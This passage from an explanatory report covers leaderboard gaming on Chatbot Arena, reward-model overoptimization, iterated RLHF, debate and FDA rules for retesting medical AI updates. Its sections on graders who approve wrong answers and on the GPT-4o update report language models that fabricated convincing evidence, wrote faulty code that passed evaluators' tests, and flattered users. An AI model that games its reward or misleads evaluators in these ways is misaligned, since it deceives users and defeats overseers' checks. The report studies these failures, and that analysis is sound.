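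This is a major advantage over a fixed pool of expert grades, which gives the same lucky result every time someone scores the same model. The advantage applies only to models that still take part in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the operators' code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight ones.

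A model that is no longer in battles keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly about one kind, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the other. Removing one model halfway changed the final ranking of all four, because its old results still influenced the others' scores. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one model's chance of beating another stays the same over time.

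### Two copies of one model

Singh and colleagues also tested selection on the real site. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that this was ordinary noise. It gave the scores as 1,069, with a margin of 27 points either way, and 1,054, with a margin of 18 to 22. The standard error of the difference is about 17 points, so two identical models would typically end up about 14 points apart. Margins this wide also suggest that each copy had only about 600 to 1,200 votes, far fewer than the 3,000 that LMArena estimated.

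Both sides are right about this result. It gives no reason to think the site measured anything incorrectly, but a developer could still have published the score of 1,069 and withdrawn the other. Keeping the better of two such scores adds about 7 points on average.

The team then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. If these scores were as noisy as those of the smaller model, the gap would be a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably a real difference in what voters liked.

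### Llama 4 falls from second place to 32nd

Meta ran its private tests shortly before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. A version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had released a different version for download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators called the ranked version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. In its launch text, which Willison also quotes, Meta had credited a score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version".

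The operators published more than 2,000 battles involving the tuned version and added the downloadable version to the site. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post of 11 April reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Luck from testing 27 variants can explain only a small part of the second place, though the abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions the two together, which might suggest that repeated testing produced the high rank. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 13 points by chance. In Cohere's experiments, a gap of 17 points spanned four other models and one of 38 points spanned nine. Even allowing for differences between parts of the leaderboard, 13 points should be worth a few places, not 30.

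The tuned version of Maverick also kept a high score once it had more votes. An example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, lists it slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a margin of error of only 8 points. Voters did prefer its answers, so the old score was misleading mainly because people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

Voters may have preferred the tuned version partly for its presentation. The site offers an adjusted ranking, called style control, that tries to separate an answer's quality from features such as length and formatting. With this adjustment, the tuned version fell from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. If voters were rewarding attractive formatting over useful content, this would be proxy overoptimization, and new votes from the same people would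 not correct it.

### Training on Arena data

A developer can also improve its score by training a model on the site's prompts and answers. To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. The rest came from Cohere's collection of examples covering instruction following, multilingual answers, mathematics and programming.

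They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

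The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's headline gain of 112%. Accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues regard the 112% figure as a conservative estimate because they did not try to find the best mixture and some companies have much more Arena data.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment shows nothing about gains on Chatbot Arena itself. This is a serious weakness in the experiment. ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the site's ranking across existing models, but a model trained to do well on one may not improve equally on the other, for example if the AI judge has preferences that human voters don't share.

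The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the gains were narrow, because training a model to write better answers in conversation may not help it choose the right option in an exam. A stronger test would have people grade the three versions on questions from another source, such as office workers' requests. If the version trained on the most Arena data also did best there, its gains would be broader than the paper suggests.

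Other evidence also suggests that Arena data could help a developer prepare for future votes. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere had received from the site. In an average month, about 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting prompts with very similar wording. A developer with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's. Collecting new votes on a repeated question removes the effect of chance in any particular vote, but a model trained on that question keeps its advantage.

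The prompts also cover some subjects much better than others. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site didn't accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters, so it couldn't test how well models handle very long documents. Tuning a model for these users may do little to improve it for a hospital or a law firm.

Even among Arena's own visitors, preferences vary a lot. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last when only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew, were counted. Rankings for small groups of voters are noisy, so the exact position may not mean much. But votes within a language agreed with one another far more than votes across the whole dataset. A developer could therefore gain points overall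 by tuning for the largest language groups while its model got worse for smaller ones.

The operators see tuning for voters as mostly beneficial. In their public reply to the audit, quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps models satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable for buyers whose needs are similar to those of the site's visitors, but new Arena votes, however many, can't show whether a higher score will be useful to other buyers.

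### Which remedies Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish the scores of all private variants, limit how many each developer may test, and change how they choose and retire models. LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional. The site's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, differ little from the April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

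| Proposal | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Not adopted; Arena shares them only with the developer |
| Allow about three private variants per developer | Not adopted; no fixed limit |
| Mark scores as provisional after private testing | Adopted in September 2025 |
| List every retired model | Adopted |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted |
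| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted; public models usually have equal chances |

Publishing every private score would let readers judge how much luck contributed to the best one. If 27 variants received 3,000 votes each and their scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, chance alone could explain the differences, and readers could subtract about 13 points from the best score. If the standard deviation were 21 points, most of the best variant's lead would be real. Publishing only the number of variants would be less useful, because the correction depends on how much the scores differ. But developers may not want rivals to see results for unreleased products, and LMArena said it had always published results only for publicly available models.

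A limit of three variants would reduce the expected gain from luck to about 5 points, compared with 14 for 50 variants. Singh and colleagues' summary suggests applying the limit to variants tested at the same time, but a company could then still test 27 in nine successive batches and use the results of each batch to design the next. Elsewhere they propose a limit for each model launch, which would prevent this. Arena knows which company supplies each model, so extra accounts should be less of a problem than they were for ImageNet.

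LMArena originally planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule it introduced on 18 September 2025 instead covers any model that the site tested anonymously before its release. The score stays "preliminary" until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the rule does not specify how many.

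The label is a warning to readers and doesn't correct the score. The policy also doesn't require Arena to discard the votes from private testing. If Arena combined them with 2,000 new votes, about 9 of the original 14 points of inflation would remain. Using only the 2,000 new votes would remove the inflation from selection, but the standard error would be about 8 points. Arena has restarted a count at least once, on 12 July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason, so this may have been unrelated to private testing.

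Other rules deal more directly with what happened with Llama 4. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or that their developers have publicly promised to release within two weeks. A developer that makes this promise must also confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical to the one on Arena. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. These rules stop a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but the company can still tune the released model for Arena's voters.

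Developers still receive data from private tests. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered them up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. Under the current rules, Arena shares conversation data to help developers improve their models, but the rules don't state a percentage. Companies that test more variants can therefore learn more about what voters want.

### Customers who are also contestants

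Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, including some of the companies it ranks. It launched its first paid product in September 2025. By December, its annualized revenue passed 30 million dollars, according to a company announcement in which LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. Roof and Drew also list Microsoft as a customer in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The Next Web reports that annualized revenue reached 100 million dollars by June 2026.

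According to the investment research firm Sacra, the fees are based on use, so customers pay more for more evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts. This differs from the database described earlier, where developers' fees pay for new data used to test everyone's systems. On Arena, visitors supply the votes, and a customer's payment buys more feedback on its own models.

Large companies still test models privately before launching them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the code name "summit" before releasing it. Arena's public policy doesn't mention a charge for such tests. If Arena charges by volume, a limit of three variants would reduce its income from its largest customers. There is no evidence that payments have changed any model's score, but Arena has a financial reason to prefer a warning label to a limit.

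## Reward models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons

Developers use human judgments to train language models as well as to rank them, but training needs far more judgments than people can supply. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Developers usually collect a limited set of human comparisons and train a reward model on them to score the answers.

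A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts the model so that the differences between these numbers match people's recorded choices as closely as possible. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena but on a different scale, where a lead of 1 means people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

The reward model can then score answers that nobody has compared. Suppose the hospital group's specialists compare 1,000 pairs of written diagnostic reports. Company A trains a reward model on their choices and uses it to score a million new reports overnight.

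Those million queries give the company no more information about the 1,000 comparisons, because the reward model no longer changes. But they give it a million chances to find reports that the reward model rates too highly. Fresh checks by the specialists expose this problem, because specialists who read those reports would notice that the ratings are too high. These checks don't show whether a company is exploiting the specialists' own mistakes.

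### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Having people grade every stage of such a search would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. The proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

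The team optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the team keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. For both methods, the team used the *KL divergence* to measure how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original probability, averaged over the new answers. At a KL divergence of 6, a typical answer is about 400 times as probable as it was at the start. Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of ln N − (N−1)/N, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

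Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score *R*, measured from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

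The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero:

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gain from picking the best of several answers falls to zero at twice the distance where it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, and scores in standard deviations of the gold score, picking the best of ten answers gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25, at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, it falls to 1.16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

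The proxy's score doesn't show where the peak is, so a developer needs new human checks to find it. Many developers add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the model close to where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score reached at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

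Luck alone cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score two points above the mean on the proxy will then average one point above the mean on the gold score. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore raises the gold score by only half as much on average, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among those the graders compared, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping.

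Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

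### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The threshold of 2,000 may be specific to their models, because later experiments produced useful reward models from 1,000 comparisons.

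They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and carry no information about any others. The best that any training method can do is therefore to pick the best of those 2*M*, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. If a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the KL divergence may not exceed *K*, the average gain is at most

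$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With *p* = 1 and no limit on *K*, the maximum gain is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, an increase of 38% for a thousand times as many comparisons.

The formula also suggests when to stop optimizing, because once *K* passes ln(1+2*pM*), a larger *K* no longer raises the limit. For 1,000 comparisons and *p* = 1, the stopping point is *K* = 7.6, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 5,400 answers. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a new prompt, it drops to the best of about 56. In practice, developers don't know *p*, so they can't calculate the stopping point, but they can use the formula to decide how to scale up optimization as they collect more data. Optimizing past the stopping point is useless with the ideal reward model in the proof and can do harm with a real one.

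To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. They used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, or about a million answers in total. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while one based on √*M* explained 80.3%. But a curve based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the results show that returns diminish sharply but don't settle the exact formula. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was looser.

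### Fresh labels during training

Developers can also collect new comparisons while they train, using answers from the latest version of the model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (*d*/*k*)(α − β ln(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

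$$d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k$$

Each doubling of the number of stages adds about 0.69β*d*. The formula must fail for very short stages, since gains would otherwise grow without limit.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, using a larger reward model in place of people to label 1,000 new comparisons in each. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, heavy optimization pushed the gold score below that of the starting model. This didn't happen in the fourth round when each round restarted from the original language model.

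The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons was less effective, but still much better than the first round, which also used 1,000. Fresh labels therefore help partly because they cover the kind of answer the model now writes, not only because they add data.

Gains were much less reliable when the team continued each round from the previous round's language model. After a language model had overoptimized twice, its average gold score never rose above zero again, even with new reward models. Mixing the old and new language models' parameters worked better but did not fix the worst cases. Restarting from the original model avoids this damage but gives up any further progress the later model might have made.

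More frequent updates can save many labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the performance of ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Frequent updating explains only part of this tenfold saving, because the method also estimates where the reward model is uncertain and requests comparisons there. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. They extrapolate that the saving would reach a thousandfold with a million labels.

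Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the language model writes the answers used to train the next reward model. Standard methods ignore this influence. The language model may then concentrate on answers that the reward model overrates, and training on those answers can entrench the error. In small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Their remedy penalizes the language model for changing the next reward model in ways that raise its own reward. This prevented the problem in simulations and in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model.

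All of these experiments used simulated graders. The reward model that labelled Asghari and colleagues' comparisons also scored their final results, so learning any of its consistent mistakes would have counted as success.

### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. A language model then gains less from an answer that only one of them overrates. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close enough to the gold scores on the starting model's answers, gains in the reward model's scores carry over to the gold scores. It uses this result to explain why averaging helps.

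The benefit depends on how different the reward models' errors are. If each has errors with standard deviation *s*, and any two models' errors correlate at ρ, the average of *m* models has an error of

$$s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

For ρ = 0.5, four models reduce the error by 21%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Experiments show the same limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that ensembles are more robust if their members differ from the start of pretraining, not only in the final training stage. Even then, all members share some failures.

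In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematical word problems using rewards from four models (itself and three from other developers) that judged whether each solution was right. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from successive rounds. With small reward models, this was no better than using the newest one alone. With larger ones, by the fourth round it did almost as well as a single reward model trained on all the comparisons.

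### Graders who approve wrong answers

The experiments above treat the gold model as correct by definition, and Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Real graders sometimes prefer answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known correct answers to test whether training makes this worse.

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on people's evaluations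 of similar arguments. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, similar to those the students tended to write.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
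| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs after training than before, so they had not become careless. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the students' own tests.

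Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered from them, so the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward models had not seen the passages at all and could only reward answers for sounding right.

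Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% in the original study. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, which had also received many incomplete problem descriptions.

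Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten their inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the passages to imitate graders who lack the time to check long sources. Their evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the study is good evidence of what can happen when training rewards persuasion and gives the model little chance to be correct, but it is weak evidence that ordinary preference training has effects this large.

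### The GPT-4o update

A clearer case involved millions of ChatGPT users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

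Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the new version based on the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems of behaviour or personality even when user trials look good.

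The user trial used conversations that had played no part in training. It still didn't reveal the problem because the trial users probably liked agreeable answers for the same reasons as the users whose ratings had trained the model. A larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely. The experts' doubts were more informative because the experts judged the model by a different standard.

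### Why noise and query limits don't help

Noise, submission limits and the Ladder all help keep a score close to what the same graders would give on new cases, so they don't remove a mistake those graders make consistently. In the first example of proxy overoptimization, confident wording raised the specialists' approval from 50% to 60%. With 1,000 reports of each kind, the difference has a standard error of only about 2 points, so Company A can discover the effect with a single comparison. A Ladder with a 2-point margin would publish the improvement, and another 10,000 grades from the same specialists would confirm it.

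A tight limit on queries may delay the discovery of subtler biases, but it also delays real improvements. Limits on KL divergence involve the same trade-off, since they restrict how far a model can move towards better answers as well as flattering ones. To correct the graders' mistake, an organiser needs evidence that doesn't depend on it or a way to help the graders see it.

### Giving the judge a critic

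In *debate*, one AI model defends an answer and another looks for flaws. This may help a judge who could not have found the flaws alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate gives weak judges better reward labels. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the proposer defended without a critic.

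The researchers scored judges using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The critic raised this score in three of five pairings of models, by 14.0 and 15.7 points on the puzzles and by 7.3 or 14.0 points on programming, depending on the judge's instructions. In those pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This helps training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

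The other two pairings showed no benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said without checking it. When one of these judges reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases, compared with 16–31% when it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish how much each problem contributed.

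Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rounds of argument, so a developer could get most of the improvement with one critique per answer. However, the judges were AI models, and every question had a checkable answer, unlike most work that needs human graders. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the improved labels, so it is unknown whether one would learn to produce errors that the critic also misses.

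## Reused test data for medical AI updates

A manufacturer that updates a medical device may need only a dozen verdicts over several years, whereas a company can query a reward model millions of times. Each verdict on a device matters more, because a wrong one can give patients a worse product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. Its public database listed over 1,250 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Many manufacturers would like to retrain these systems as data accumulate, and they need labelled cases to test every new version.

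### Why new test cases are expensive

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes several devices that their makers might want to update. One checks brain scans for blocked arteries. To test it, the manufacturer needed neuroradiologists to read the same scans. Another is a blood test for early cancer. Its results are checked against doctors' diagnoses over the next 30 months, so a new set of test cases could take that long to complete. In the meantime, the blood test results might change what doctors look for.

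Rare diseases raise the cost further. If one patient in 100 has the disease, finding 100 diseased cases takes about 10,000 patients, although the FDA allows manufacturers to add diseased cases to a test set. The FDA also says the clinicians who establish the correct answers should not be the ones who use the device in the clinical study, so a manufacturer needs two groups of clinicians. Old cases also become less useful when hospitals replace their scanners.

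### What an approval or refusal reveals

Suppose Company A's diagnostic system is already on the market, and a regulator uses the hospital group's 1,000 diagnoses to test updates. The regulator reports only whether each update passed. If an update passes, the company knows that the change probably did well on these cases and can make more changes like it, and if it fails, the company can try the opposite change.

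Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who does this. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The simulation measured performance by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that a system gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system has an AUC of 1.

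The simulated developer started with the best possible model, so no change could improve it. She altered the weight of one irrelevant variable at a time and changed it further whenever the regulator approved. The test set had 100 cases, and she made 50 submissions. When each test had a 10% risk of a wrong approval, at least one bad update passed in 75% of the 400 runs. According to the tests, the AUC had risen by at least 0.02 by the end, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

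Adding noise to reported scores is one possible protection. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) adapted Thresholdout, the noisy holdout described earlier, to the AUC. This is difficult when few patients have the disease. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have it, exchanging one of them for another diseased patient can change the AUC by 0.01, while exchanging any patient changes accuracy by at most 0.001. The AUC therefore needs about ten times as much noise for the same degree of privacy. Feng and colleagues, who include Gossmann, consider such methods impractical for many applications.

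### Sharing out a fixed risk of error

Their alternative keeps the one-bit answers and limits the chance of approving any unacceptable update in the series, for instance to 10%. The simplest way to do this is to divide the 10% equally among all the tests that could arise. With 15 updates, the tree of possible approvals and refusals contains 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 tests, so each test gets a risk of about 0.0003%.

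A test this strict would reject most real improvements. Suppose that on 100 of the 1,000 cases, one of Company A's old and new versions is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about 1 point. A single update would need a lead of 1.3 points to pass at the 10% level, and each of 15 updates fixed in advance would need 2.5 points. If the 10% is split equally across the whole tree, an update needs 4.5 points.

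Feng and colleagues recover some of this lost power by recycling the risk. When an update passes, most of its share of the risk goes to the next test and the rest to later ones. The chance of making at least one error still stays within the limit, because if the approved update is acceptable, approving it was not an error and its share is still available. If the update is unacceptable, an error has already happened, and further errors don't affect whether there was at least one.

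The regulator can also relax a test slightly when an update is nearly identical to one that just failed, because the new update has little extra chance of passing by luck. In another version of the method, the developer writes down an exact plan for future updates. The regulator scores the planned models in secret, and the more closely the real updates resemble them, the less strict the tests need to be.

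In a second simulation, a developer retrained a model on new data and could submit up to 15 updates for testing on a set of 800 cases. The average number of approvals was two with equal shares, 4.5 with recycling, 5 with recycling and an allowance for similarity, and 5.5 with the method that used an advance plan. The final approved model had an AUC of about 0.80 with the advance plan and 0.75 with equal shares. After each approval, the next update had to beat the original model by a further 0.01, so the approvals gave a lower limit on the total improvement without the regulator publishing a score.

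The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care data. In this test, a model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, and the test set held 500 admissions. The differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then slowed down. The correct answers came from blood-pressure readings, so this experiment doesn't show how well the methods handle disagreement between human experts.

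### How small permitted losses add up

A regulator may accept a slightly less accurate update if it is cheaper or better in some other way. A *non-inferiority test* checks that the new version is worse than a reference version by no more than a permitted margin. If the reference is always the latest approved version, each update can pass while being slightly worse than the last, and the product can steadily decline. Statisticians who study drug trials call this *bio-creep*.

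Suppose Company A's system is right on 90% of patients, and each update is allowed to lose up to 1 percentage point of accuracy but loses 0.8. After ten updates, accuracy is 82%, although every update met the standard. New test cases would not prevent this decline, because each update was judged correctly. Bio-creep is therefore a different problem from adaptive overfitting, though a manufacturer can have both.

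Sampling error slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If two equally accurate versions differ in correctness on 10% of cases, the regulator needs about 6,200 cases for an 80% chance of confirming, at the 5% level, that the new one is no more than 1 percentage point worse. With that many new cases each time, an update that is 0.8 points worse passes about one time in eight, so a persistent manufacturer would need about 80 attempts to get ten approved. With 1,000 cases, even an equally accurate update would pass only 26% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the regulator would have to widen the margin to about 2.5 points, and ten updates could then lower accuracy by up to 25 points. A small pool makes bio-creep worse because it encourages regulators to set wide margins.

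Feng and colleagues produced the effect in simulations that tracked *sensitivity* (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it clears). The margin was 5 points. Each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so every two consecutive updates lowered both. When the regulator compared each version only with the latest approved one, about nine updates passed on average, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%.

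Manufacturers may have commercial reasons to keep changing a product without improving it. Feng and colleagues note that drug companies have used such changes to extend patents, to make comparison harder for competitors and to sell a supposedly better product.

### Which version to compare with

The reference version determines how far a product's accuracy can fall. Suppose Company A's first update raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, and the company then proposes six more, each 0.8 points less accurate than the one before. The permitted loss is still 1 point, and the regulator has enough cases to measure accuracy exactly.

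| The new version must be close to | Updates approved | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 7 | 88.2% |
| The original version | 6 | 89.0% |
| Both the original and the latest version | 6 | 89.0% |
| Every version approved so far | 2 | 92.2% |

Comparing each update only with the original version stops the product from falling far below its starting point, but it can still lose all its later improvements. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. The rule that compared proposals only with the original approved about 42 updates and ended with both measures at 75%. A stricter rule, which compared each proposal with every approved version, ended at 80%.

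This stricter policy tests a proposal against the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window (in the simulations, 0.2 in about 15 rounds). Once a test leaves the window, its share of the risk becomes available again, so the regulator can keep approving updates. But over 150 rounds, the limit allows about two bad approvals. A related policy lets companies earn a larger allowance by proving that a new version is better than the last proven improvement.

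Cautious approval also delays good updates. When the simulated developer retrained on growing data, the final model under the stricter policy was almost as good as it would have been if the regulator had approved every update. But over the whole period, the approved models' sensitivity averaged 82.5%, compared with 92.2% under immediate approval.

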